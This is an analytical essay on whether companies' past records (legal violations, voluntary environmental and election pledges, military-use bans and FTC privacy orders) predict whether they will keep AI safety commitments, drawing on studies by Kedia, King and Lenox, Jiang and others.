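For AI safety, whether companies that break one kind of rule also break others matters more than whether they repeat the same offence. Criminologists call offenders who keep to one kind of offence specialists, and those who commit several kinds generalists. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues explain that the two patterns suggest different causes. If a company breaks mainly one type of rule, the cause is probably specific to that field, such as a lack of the expertise needed to comply. Breaking many types is more likely to result from something about the whole company, such as its culture or structure.

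A company's privacy record can help predict its conduct on AI safety only if what caused the privacy violations also affects its AI work. Suppose a company exposed users' data because its engineers had never built a system to track who could see it. That failure has little bearing on whether the company will test a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. But if the engineers had asked to delay the product until they could build such a system, and executives had refused because a competitor was about to launch, the same executives might also refuse to delay a model.

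Researchers have hardly studied whether companies that commit one kind of offence also commit others. Most of the 33 studies in the review cover only one or two kinds, and those that cover more usually add them together. Only one, by Baucus and Near, analysed different kinds separately. It found that broadly the same company characteristics predicted all of them, with some exceptions for antitrust. This is only indirect evidence that the same companies commit different kinds of offence. Large companies might be more likely to pollute and more likely to fix prices, for instance, without the same large companies doing both.

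The review adds a calculation by Meester and colleagues, who went back to data on 1,415 violations of six kinds of law by 582 companies in 14 industries. They gave each industry a diversity score, which is higher when violations are spread over more kinds of law. The scores ranged from 0.42 in oil refining and metal manufacturing to 0.95 in metal products, and the researchers concluded that offending was general rather than specialised in most industries. However, an industry can have varied violations even if each company in it specialises. For example, one clothing maker might underpay its staff, while another pollutes a river and a third fixes prices.

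Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues describe the evidence for generalists as limited. That evidence is enough to make a company's privacy record worth considering in a forecast about AI safety, but far from enough to assume that the company will behave the same way there.

### Predicting false accounts from unrelated violations

A better test is whether violations in some fields predict misconduct in a different one. In *Profiling*, Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017) tested whether US listed companies that had broken rules on products, competition, labour and the environment were more likely to publish false accounts later. Their sample covered thousands of companies.

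The researchers collected federal records from 1994 to 2011, including product recalls, antitrust investigations, and violations of workplace safety and pay rules. For the environment, they used toxic emissions relative to sales, because the emissions data did not identify violations. Each year, they ranked companies within each industry from 1 to 10 in each of the four fields, with 10 for the worst tenth, and gave a 0 to companies with nothing recorded. They added the four ranks into a yearly score between 0 and 40, then averaged it over five years so that one bad year would not dominate.

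They then checked whether the company misreported its finances in the following year, using four signs of trouble:

- a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published;
- a restatement of a more serious kind, correcting accounts that had made the company look better than it was;
- an enforcement action over accounting by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator;
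- a class action, in which shareholders sue together over misleading accounts.

Companies with worse records did worse on all four. The table shows the estimated probability of each event in a given year for a company with an average record and for one whose record was one standard deviation worse, with all other characteristics held at their averages. Standard deviation is a common measure of how widely companies differ.

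| Later event | Average record | Record one standard deviation worse | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any restatement | 12% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Restatement of overstated results | 0.8% | 0.9% | 12.5% |
| SEC enforcement action | 0.44% | 0.55% | 25% |
| Class action | 0.9% | 1.0% | 11.1% |

(The paper's introduction gives the 12.5 percent increase for restatements in general, but the detailed results show that it applies only to the more serious kind.)

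The relative increases sound much more impressive than the probabilities. The new probability is the base rate multiplied by one plus the increase. If 2 percent of companies commit some offence and a bad record raises the risk by 25 percent, the probability for a company with a bad record is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 percent. Among 1,000 such companies, 25 would offend instead of 20.

The same relative increase adds far more percentage points when the base rate is high. Among the Seoul signatories, 40 percent had not published the safety framework they promised, and a 25 percent increase on that base would give 50 percent. The statistical model that Kedia and colleagues used multiplies odds rather than probabilities. This makes a negligible difference at a base rate of 2 percent, but at 40 percent, multiplying the odds by 1.25 gives 45 percent instead of 50. Both results are only illustrations, because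 an estimate from accounting enforcement may not apply to AI pledges.

One standard deviation is also a fairly small difference in this study, since most companies had no recorded violations. A company that was in the worst tenth of its industry in one unrelated field for five years in a row would score 10. If the model holds that far from the average, the published figures imply that such a company had about a 15 percent chance of a restatement, compared with 11 percent for a company with a clean record, and about a 0.8 percent chance of an SEC enforcement action, compared with 0.4 percent.

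Kedia and colleagues also checked whether other differences between companies could explain the result. It held when they accounted for how strongly the chief executive's wealth depended on the share price and for weaknesses in internal controls (the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud). It weakened somewhat when they accounted for shareholders' rights and takeover defences. When they matched companies that had violations with similar companies that had none, the link remained clear for restatements and SEC enforcement but not for the other two outcomes.

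Another finding supports Sutherland's suspicion about industries. The average record of the other companies in an industry also predicted a company's false accounts, and its coefficient in the model was larger than the one for the company's own record. The company's own record still added some predictive value after accounting for the industry's. But misconduct that is common in an industry raises the risk for all its companies and doesn't help to rank them. All four of the AI developers that weakened their pause commitments justified it by pointing to competitors, which looks more like a problem of the industry than of one company's character.

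### Penalties and restatements in a newer sample

Miller (2024), in *Non-financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements*, repeated the test with a newer source, Violation Tracker, a database of penalties from many US agencies run by the nonprofit Good Jobs First. Miller linked it to the accounts of 6,297 companies between 2000 and 2019, and left out SEC penalties because they might be for the same accounting that led to the restatement.

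Companies were 1.5 percentage points more likely to issue a restatement in a year when they received a penalty than in comparable years without one. Across the whole sample, the probability of a restatement in a given year was about 9 percent. The probability of a restatement later in the period was about 22 percent across the sample, and it was 7.5 points higher after a penalty. It was 5 points higher after workplace safety penalties alone and 8 points higher after environmental penalties.

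These effects look larger than those Kedia and colleagues found, partly because Miller counted restatements over many future years instead of one. The estimate also depends heavily on how Miller adjusted the data. Before adjustment, the correlation between a penalty and a later restatement was only 0.013, which works out to a gap of about 2 percentage points. Miller matched companies by industry, profitability, age, debt and several other characteristics, but not directly by size, which is a serious omission because large companies receive more penalties and have more complicated accounts.

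A restatement is also weak evidence of dishonesty, because companies restate their accounts after honest errors and misread accounting rules as well as after fraud. If penalties predict restatements, this may be because some companies are badly organised and make mistakes everywhere. For AI safety, carelessness could be nearly as dangerous as dishonesty, but it would affect different pledges. A disorganised company might miss the deadline for a risk report, while a dishonest one might publish the report on time but leave out the worst result.

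Other research that Miller discusses is mixed. Altamuro and colleagues found that US drug companies that failed inspections by the Food and Drug Administration were more likely to restate their accounts. But in Taiwan, Chang and colleagues found no link between weak controls over a company's operations and restatements.

### Banks that did badly in two crises

Banks provide evidence on a different question, whether organisations learn from a disaster. In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its debt, and banks around the world lost money. A much larger financial crisis began nine years later. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) compared how 347 US banks and other financial companies performed in both crises.

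The researchers tested two opposing predictions. If banks learn from painful experience, those that suffered most in 1998 should have done better than others in 2007 and 2008. If a bank's losses result from a way of doing business that it doesn't change, the same banks should have suffered again. The researchers measured the 1998 losses by the fall in each bank's share price from the start of August to its lowest point that year, and performance in the later crisis by the return on its shares from July 2007 to December 2008.

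Banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again in the later one. For every percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost an extra 0.66 points a year in the later crisis. The worst performers accounted for nearly all of this relationship. The fifth of banks that had done worst in 1998 had returns 23 points a year lower than the fifth that had done best, or 17 points lower after allowing for debt, size and other differences. The three groups in between did not differ clearly from the best.

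Banks with worse returns in 1998 were also more likely to fail later. Between July 2007 and the end of 2009, 26 of the 347 banks failed, or 7.5 percent. A bank whose 1998 return was one standard deviation lower was 5 percentage points more likely to fail. That is an increase of two-thirds, much larger than the relative increases for false accounts. Even so, a bank whose risk of failure was 12.5 percent instead of 7.5 percent would survive seven times out of eight.

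Fahlenbrach and colleagues quote the chief executive of the investment bank Lehman Brothers as saying in 2008, "We learned a ton in '98". Lehman went bankrupt that September. But Credit Suisse did relatively well in the later crisis, and one of its senior executives told one of the researchers that the bank had learned a lot from its earlier difficulties. Based on the statistics, Lehman's experience seems more typical, so outsiders should probably give little weight to a company's own claim that it has changed and instead ask what it now does differently.

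Some of the banks' traits had persisted from one crisis to the next. Banks that did badly in both had borrowed more, relied more on short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew, and grown faster in the years before. Poor performance was no more likely to repeat at banks that had kept the same chief executive.

The study has two limits as a guide to whether companies keep their promises. It includes only banks that existed in both 1998 and 2006, so it leaves out any that collapsed or were taken over in between. More importantly, losing money in a crisis isn't misconduct. Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that a risky strategy may have served shareholders well on average, even if it made failure more likely. The study is therefore evidence that organisations repeat risky behaviour in similar circumstances, but not that they break promises.

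### Why bad records might persist

Kedia and colleagues favour culture as the explanation for their results. Where managers care more about finishing a job than about how employees do it, staff may cut corners on both safety and accounting. If this is right, a company with a bad record should also behave badly on AI, at least while its culture lasts. But the researchers inferred the role of culture from a link that remained after they had allowed for other explanations. They did not measure culture directly, so something else they did not measure could be the real cause.

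One possible explanation for repeat misconduct is complexity. A company with 200 subsidiaries has more factories where someone can break a safety rule, and more sets of accounts to combine correctly, than a simpler company does. Kedia and colleagues allowed for a company's market value and age but not for the complexity of its structure. Two studies in the 2026 review by Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues suggest that this matters. In both, a company's age was unrelated to financial misconduct once the researchers allowed for complexity, which tends to increase with age.

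Size by itself can also make a company look worse than it is. Another study in the review found that companies with more facilities had more environmental violations in total but fewer per facility. Ranking companies by total violations would therefore make the largest look worst, and using the rate per facility might reverse the order. Fahlenbrach and colleagues controlled for size, so it does not explain their bank results, but past losses were predictive only among the larger half of their banks.

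Persistence may also come from a company's business model, or how it makes money. A bank that relies on short-term loans is vulnerable in every crisis, whatever its managers' ethics. The published version of the bank study left open which explanation was right. According to Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2012), the study's results fit a persistent risk culture "and/or" a persistent business model. The distinction matters for AI because a business model may not extend to a new product. A company that violated privacy law because it earned its money from targeted advertising may have much less motive to do so in a division that sells AI models by subscription. But the pressure to launch before competitors could be just as strong in both businesses.

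Pressure for profit may also lead a company to offend in several fields. Miller describes research linking workplace injuries and underpaid wages to companies' attempts to improve their reported earnings. Managers can meet a profit target by spending less on safety, underpaying staff or manipulating the accounts, and a manager under enough pressure may do all three. Kedia and colleagues partly addressed this explanation by allowing for profitability and executive pay, but they could not rule it out because they could not observe the targets that companies set for their managers.

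Detection bias is the hardest explanation to exclude. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues point out that inspectors who find a violation often return to check that the company has fixed it, and may find more violations on the second visit. Some agencies are also more active than others, as Oberheim and colleagues note, so a company's record depends on which agency supervises it. They also cite research by Soltes, who found that large companies' internal investigations had uncovered more misconduct than appeared in public records.

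Kedia and colleagues partly addressed this problem. They ranked companies within industries, which removes the effect of regulators watching one industry more closely than another. They also interviewed SEC enforcement officials, who said the agency relied mainly on tips from whistleblowers and did not use a database of other agencies' violations to choose its targets. The SEC was therefore probably not investigating companies simply because of their safety records. But a company already in trouble may attract more attention from journalists, lawyers and its own auditors, any of whom could uncover false accounts that would have gone unnoticed at another company.

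The bank study largely avoids detection bias, because share prices fall whether or not a regulator is watching. It also found the strongest persistence of the three studies, but it measured the same kind of event twice. Predicting a company's conduct on AI safety from its conduct on privacy involves two different fields, as the studies by Kedia and colleagues and by Miller did. Those studies measured smaller effects, which depended on who was looking for misconduct.

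## How earlier voluntary pledges were kept

Companies' other voluntary promises are a closer comparison for AI safety pledges than their violations of law. In a comparison of environmental codes, Nash observed that trade associations have imposed them on their members only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. AI companies are now in a similar position to the one the chemical industry was in earlier.

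### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

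The codes required companies to take certain actions but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without naming an amount. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

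To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox compared members with chemical companies that had not joined, using federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. These plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, 130 to 160 of which were members at any given time.

1. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
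2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount.
3. They averaged the scores of each company's plants and compared how members' and non-members' averages changed from year to year.

Members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more than their size and line of business would predict. King and Lenox had expected this because companies with poor records gain most from a label that makes them look like everyone else, and nothing stopped them from joining. Signing up was therefore weak evidence of a worse record.

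After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting, unmeasured differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Their firmest conclusion was that they found no evidence that membership had sped up improvement.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. Lenox attributed the progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Anyone who had looked only at members would have seen emissions fall and concluded that the programme was making them keep their promise. Likewise, the American Chemistry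 Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6 percent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but doesn't show what the same companies would have emitted without the programme.

### Later estimates and outside certification

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, which makes its effect hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger argued in an early draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this choice could have distorted King and Lenox's results in either direction. Companies struggling to cut pollution might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was, or companies that were going to cut pollution anyway might have joined, which would make it look more effective.

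The study used pressure on a company's other plants, which could push the company to join without directly affecting the plant being measured. Suppose local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then requires less extra work, because Dow has to do some of it anyway, but emissions at its Louisiana plant do not directly change. If the Louisiana plant's emissions then differ from those of similar plants, membership is a plausible cause. The method fails if Dow also installs the same new equipment in Louisiana.

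The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable non-member plants. Pollution across the sample fell by 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

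The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Estimates for the same period suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. One likely reason is that members had more to gain from keeping this part of the pledge, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions.

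The association strengthened the programme in the 2000s. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that government rules covered 13 percent of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, so membership had come to mean little more than obeying the law. From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member, with first audits to be completed by the end of 2007. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require its emissions to be below any particular level.

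Certification had an effect on emissions that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The final version of the study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no measurable effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Some members had gone through a voluntary peer review since 1996, so certification may have been a smaller change than it sounds.

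The audits in the September 2026 White House accord have a similar design, because they cover a company's internal controls and the accord sets no limit on how much risk a model may pose. A company could pass the audit and still release models no safer than before.

### What became of companies' 2020 emissions targets

Climate targets are much more precise than the chemical industry's codes because they usually name a percentage and a year. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, traced what happened to 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. They used the companies' own reports to CDP, an organisation that collects climate information from businesses. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or most of the emissions from the energy it bought.

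| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed the target | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it before meeting it | 320 | 30.7% |

More than three times as many companies silently dropped a target as admitted to missing one. Finnair, for example, left its 2020 target out of its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It included two new targets instead, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

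The success rate depends on how one counts the dropped targets. Of the 721 companies that reported a final result, 633 (88 percent) met their target. Another 320 dropped their target without reporting a result, and counting all of them as failures lowers the success rate to 61 percent. The true rate is probably in between, because some companies had replaced their dropped target with a more ambitious one. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for some of the 320, and 63.2 percent of those would have missed. If the same was true of all 320, about 72 percent of the 1,041 companies reached their targets.

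The 72 percent figure may overstate the success rate. A company that met one target and dropped another counted as a success, and the sample left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether. The companies with 2020 targets also performed better environmentally than others that reported to CDP, the opposite of what King and Lenox found in the chemical industry. The pandemic is a poor explanation for the missing results, since only 15 percent of the companies that dropped a target did so in 2020.

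Companies that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, and only 26 of those acknowledged the failure. News organisations reported only three of the 88 failures. On average, the companies' share prices did not react, shareholders did not file more environmental proposals, and rating agencies did not lower their environmental scores. Yet announcing the targets years earlier had improved the companies' environmental scores and the tone of their press coverage.

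The three companies in the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted the failure themselves. After articles with the failure in the headline, shares fell by about 4 percent at FedEx and 6 percent at Kraft Heinz, relative to what market movements would predict. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that companies that admit failures may lose more market value than those that say nothing. Judging AI companies by the breaches they admit likewise risks encouraging them not to disclose breaches.

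### The Munich accord on AI and elections

On 16 February 2024, twenty technology companies announced an accord at the Munich Security Conference on AI-generated material meant to deceive voters. The number of signatories later rose to 27, according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, TikTok and X. The companies made eight commitments, such as detecting and labelling this material, assessing their models for the risk of misuse, and telling the public what they were doing.

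At the time, PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggested that the vague commitments and lack of binding requirements had probably helped to attract such varied companies. The commitments were also hard to score because several listed only what a company's response "might include".

A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assessed the results. The center, a law and policy institute at New York University, had praised the accord when the companies signed it. The center looked at three opportunities the companies had to report their progress. About 85 percent of them gave some information in response to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024. Fewer than half contributed to an update on the accord's website that September, and only 12 answered a request from the center in December.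 Six companies responded all three times: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

The companies that did report addressed, on average, about two-thirds of the eight commitments. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures. Amazon's emailed reply to the Brennan Center described its security certificates and invisible watermarks at length but never mentioned elections (Brennan Center, 2025).

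These results measure how well companies reported, and are much weaker evidence of what they did. The Brennan Center accepted every claim as true without checking it and treated silence as failure, as it explains in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Almost two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, and the rest to companies whose reports left out a commitment. Anthropic received one because its letter to Warner did not discuss educating the public. The center rated Google's work on public education "partially met" based on a vague sentence on the accord's website and "met" based on a detailed letter to Warner. Most of the failures therefore belong under "impossible to verify". The exceptions are failures on the promise to be transparent, which a company broke by staying silent.

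The accord had no auditors and no agreed measures of progress. It applied only to elections in 2024, so weaker safeguards in 2026 would not breach it, but later conduct shows how long its effects lasted. In October 2026, Ahmed and Doyle repeated that spring's tests of whether six AI image generators would produce fake election pictures, and found that only one company had made real safety improvements (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). The same week, senior Democrats in Congress accused technology companies of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*, 2026).

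### The bans on military use

Four AI companies relaxed their own limits on military and intelligence work within about a year.

| Company | Earlier rule | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Banned "military and warfare" uses of its models | January 2024: deleted those words but kept a ban on developing weapons or harming people | Its rules would be clearer, and some national security work, such as cyber defence, fitted its mission |
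| Anthropic | Restricted surveillance and weapons work by its customers | June 2024: let selected government agencies use its models for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, but kept the ban on designing weapons | Selected agencies could put its models to beneficial use |
| Meta | Banned military, warfare and espionage uses of Llama, its freely downloadable models | November 2024: exempted US agencies and contractors working on national security | American open models should stay ahead of China's |
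| Google | Ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: deleted its list of AI uses it would not pursue | Countries were competing for leadership in AI, and democracies should lead |

Google's pledge was the oldest and most explicit. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. That June, Google published principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. The ban on weapons work lasted until February 2025.

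It is harder to establish whether Google fully kept the pledge during those years. In 2021, Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google said the contract was not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, but some of its employees did not believe this, and outsiders could not inspect how the government used the service.

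A promise never to do something has no due date, so the share of such promises kept so far is not very informative. The day before Google deleted its ban, a scorer might have recorded almost seven years of compliance. Asking how long a ban is likely to last is more useful. Meta's ban, which first appeared in the Llama 2 licence in July 2023, lasted about 16 months.

All four companies relaxed their rules, so their histories would not have helped anyone predict which ones would. Google and Meta had long records, while Anthropic had existed for only three years. All four faced a government that wanted to buy AI and the argument that China would gain if American companies held back. The companies also cited competitors among their reasons for weakening their pause commitments. But the changes differed in scope, since Google removed its whole list while OpenAI and Anthropic kept explicit bans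 on weapons work.

In February 2026, Anthropic kept two of its remaining limits on the use of its Claude models when the Pentagon wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it included similar limits. Anthropic had earlier loosened its rules for intelligence agencies, but anyone who predicted from this that it would give way whenever the government pressed would have been wrong.

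### Which pledges companies keep

The cost of keeping a promise is the feature most consistently related to whether companies kept it. Companies in health care, finance, property and information technology, which emit relatively little carbon, were the most likely to meet their 2020 targets, and those in energy and materials were the least likely. Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the company missed it, so the difficulty of cutting emissions in an industry seems to have mattered more than the percentage cut a company promised. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 is an exception to this pattern.

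It is easier to tell when a company has broken a precise pledge, but 320 companies still dropped their precise targets. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that a company will miss a precise pledge separately from the chance that it will withdraw the pledge.

The evidence on outside checks is mixed. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's environmental effects. Vidovic and colleagues reviewed research on that standard, and the two studies they considered most systematic both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Another study found no link between certification and lower emissions. Certification may not change what a company does if the auditor only confirms that the company has a procedure.

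Audits may work better when backed by penalties. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear companies police each other's safety. Earlier research credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. It twice gave the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its own assessments of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since named the threat of outside discipline and impartial checks on compliance as features of effective programmes. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so its success may not transfer to AI developers who are racing each other.

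Pressure can also backfire. In countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, 57 percent of companies met their 2020 targets, compared with 71 percent elsewhere, and most of the difference came from dropped targets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under scrutiny may have preferred to drop a target rather than miss it openly. Alternatively, companies in less regulated countries may have exaggerated their success. However, companies with more press coverage of their greenhouse gas emissions met their targets more often and dropped them less often.

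These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. The Munich accord was vague and had no auditors or penalties, so nobody can tell which weakness mattered most. The nuclear scheme had both strong checks and strong penalties, and its success is equally hard to attribute to either.

### Whether one broken pledge predicts the next

None of these studies tests whether a company that broke one voluntary pledge was more likely to break its next one. Such a test would be the closest equivalent to the inference people make about AI companies, and evidence about repeated violations of law is only a partial substitute.

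Climate targets would be a good way to test whether companies that keep one pledge tend to keep the next. Many companies have set one target after another, as Finnair did, and those for 2025 have now come due. A researcher could compare how often companies that met, missed or dropped their 2020 targets went on to meet their 2025 ones. The researcher would have to compare companies within the same industry, since an oil company might otherwise appear unreliable only because its emissions are hard to cut.

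Jiang and colleagues found that companies that eventually missed or dropped their 2020 targets were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. If an AI pledge has intermediate steps, such as hiring an auditor before completing an audit, a company's progress on those steps may be a better guide to whether it will keep the pledge than its record on an older promise about something else.

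## Reading a company's privacy record

Google, Meta, Microsoft and Apple were making public promises about personal data long before they made any about AI safety. US law let the companies decide much of what they promised, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could charge a company with deception if it didn't treat users' data as it had said it would. Privacy policies therefore contain many old promises, some of which the FTC has checked against what the company did.

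### How to code the record

Two people who read the same history can arrive at very different totals, so a coder should write down the same facts about every case:

1. what the company promised, in its own words;
2. what it did, with the dates of the conduct as well as the date of any penalty;
3. whether the company admitted it, a court or regulator ruled on it, or the company settled without admitting anything;
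4. whether an order already bound the company on that subject;
5. how many people the conduct affected, and how it came to light.

Most FTC privacy cases end in a settlement. A complaint means the agency has reason to believe a company broke the law, not that anyone has proved it. Counting only proven violations would exclude almost every case, so a researcher comparing companies has to include settled allegations and treat them the same way for each one.

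The total also depends on what is counted. The FTC's first case against Facebook listed seven broken promises, while its first case against Google described about four. Facebook therefore looks nearly twice as bad if we count promises, although the two companies are equal if we count cases. But all of Google's broken promises came from the launch of one product, whereas Facebook's involved its settings, apps, advertising and handling of deleted accounts. Separate decisions to break a promise are harder to count, but their number is closer to what a forecaster wants to know.

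Breaches of an existing order should have their own column because they are stronger evidence than first offences. The company had already been warned, set up a compliance programme and become liable to fines. However, a company that never had an order cannot breach one. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also says that a second violation often falls outside the terms of the first settlement, so the FTC has to start again. A company under a broadly worded order is therefore more likely to be recorded as a repeat offender than one under a narrow order, even if they behave identically.

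It is better to compare companies of similar size, and to record the number of people affected separately as a measure of harm, than to divide violations by the number of users, because a company makes a promise once, however many people read it. Division would make almost anything Facebook did look negligible, and it would make Upromise, a far smaller reward service for families saving for college, look terrible. Upromise paid $500,000 in 2017 to settle charges that it had breached a 2012 order, according to BakerHostetler.

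Regulatory attention is harder to adjust for. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, filed complaints about Microsoft, Google and Facebook before the FTC brought its first privacy case against each. Government Technology reported that the group's head called the Microsoft case the most significant on internet privacy up to then, partly because the company was so prominent. Campaigners with few staff reasonably choose famous targets, which adds to detection bias.

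Researchers can avoid this problem by testing many products in the same way. *Longitudinal Compliance Analysis of Android Applications with Privacy Policies* (2021) compared what 405 Android apps did with what their privacy policies disclosed, and found that compliance fell from 33 percent in 2011 to 11 percent in 2016. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on web tracking, cites several studies that found similar gaps on many websites. Broken privacy promises were therefore common in the years when the FTC was pursuing the large platforms, so one broken promise does little to distinguish a company from others in its industry.

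### Three companies that paid for breaching their orders

In November 2011 the FTC charged that Facebook had repeatedly made public information that it had told users they could keep private. For example, when users shared posts with "Friends Only", apps that their friends used could still access those posts. The FTC also alleged that Facebook gave personal information to advertisers after promising not to. The settlement barred further misrepresentations and required outside audits every two years for 20 years. It became final on 10 August 2012, according to the FTC's case file.

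The FTC (2019) alleged that about four months later Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy page warning users about their friends' apps, although the apps were still receiving the users' data. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop this sharing, but it separately told developers with existing apps that they had another year. The FTC alleged that the company did not fully stop until at least June 2018. Facebook had also asked for phone numbers to secure accounts without disclosing that it would use them for advertising. Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission* recounts that Zuckerberg had argued to Congress that the company was not violating the order. MPR News (2019) reported that Facebook admitted no wrongdoing when it agreed to pay $5 billion.

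Google's first case concerned Buzz, a social network it launched inside Gmail in 2010. Google's privacy policy said it would ask for consent before using personal information for a new purpose. The FTC alleged that Google used Gmail data for Buzz without asking and enrolled some people in parts of the network after they had clicked "Nah, go to my inbox". Users complained that Buzz had exposed their most frequent email contacts, who sometimes included former spouses, patients or employers.

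The breach of Google's Buzz order involved an unrelated product. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that Safari's default settings would block a Google advertising cookie, a small file that tracks what someone does online. The FTC charged that for several months in 2011 and 2012, Google used an exception in those settings to place the cookie anyway. The order applied because its ban on misrepresenting users' control over their information wasn't limited to Buzz.

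The FTC's first case against Twitter was about security. Twitter's privacy policy described how it protected users' information, but hackers gained administrative control of the service twice between January and May 2009, according to the FTC. The resulting order barred Twitter for 20 years from misleading people about security and privacy. From 2013, Twitter asked users for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use those details to target them. The FTC alleged that more than 140 million people provided this information between 2014 and 2019.

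| | Facebook | Google | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order became final | August 2012 | October 2011 | March 2011 |
| Time from order to alleged breach | About 4 months | At most a few months | About 2 to 3 years |
| Time from order to penalty | Nearly 7 years | About 10 months | About 11 years |
| Penalty | $5 billion | $22.5 million | $150 million |
| Chief executive at the time of the first offence | Mark Zuckerberg | Eric Schmidt | Evan Williams |
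| Chief executive at the time of the breach | Mark Zuckerberg | Larry Page | Dick Costolo, then Jack Dorsey |

Twitter's breach ended before Musk bought the company in October 2022. Anyone who counts the breach as part of xAI's record assumes that a company's habits outlast a change of owner.

The two time gaps in the table can be very different. Someone who coded these companies in 2015 would have recorded an early order and no later breach for Facebook and Twitter, although both were allegedly already in breach. A few years without a known breach are therefore weak evidence that a company is keeping its word. The same applies to AI pledges from 2023 and 2024 that no company has yet been caught breaking.

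The size of a penalty is a poor measure of how serious a breach was. Facebook's penalty was more than 200 times Google's, partly because the FTC's approach had changed since 2012, when Google's $22.5 million was the most the agency had ever obtained for the breach of an order. Facebook's penalty came to about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, and Twitter's was about 3 percent of its annual revenue, according to CBS News.

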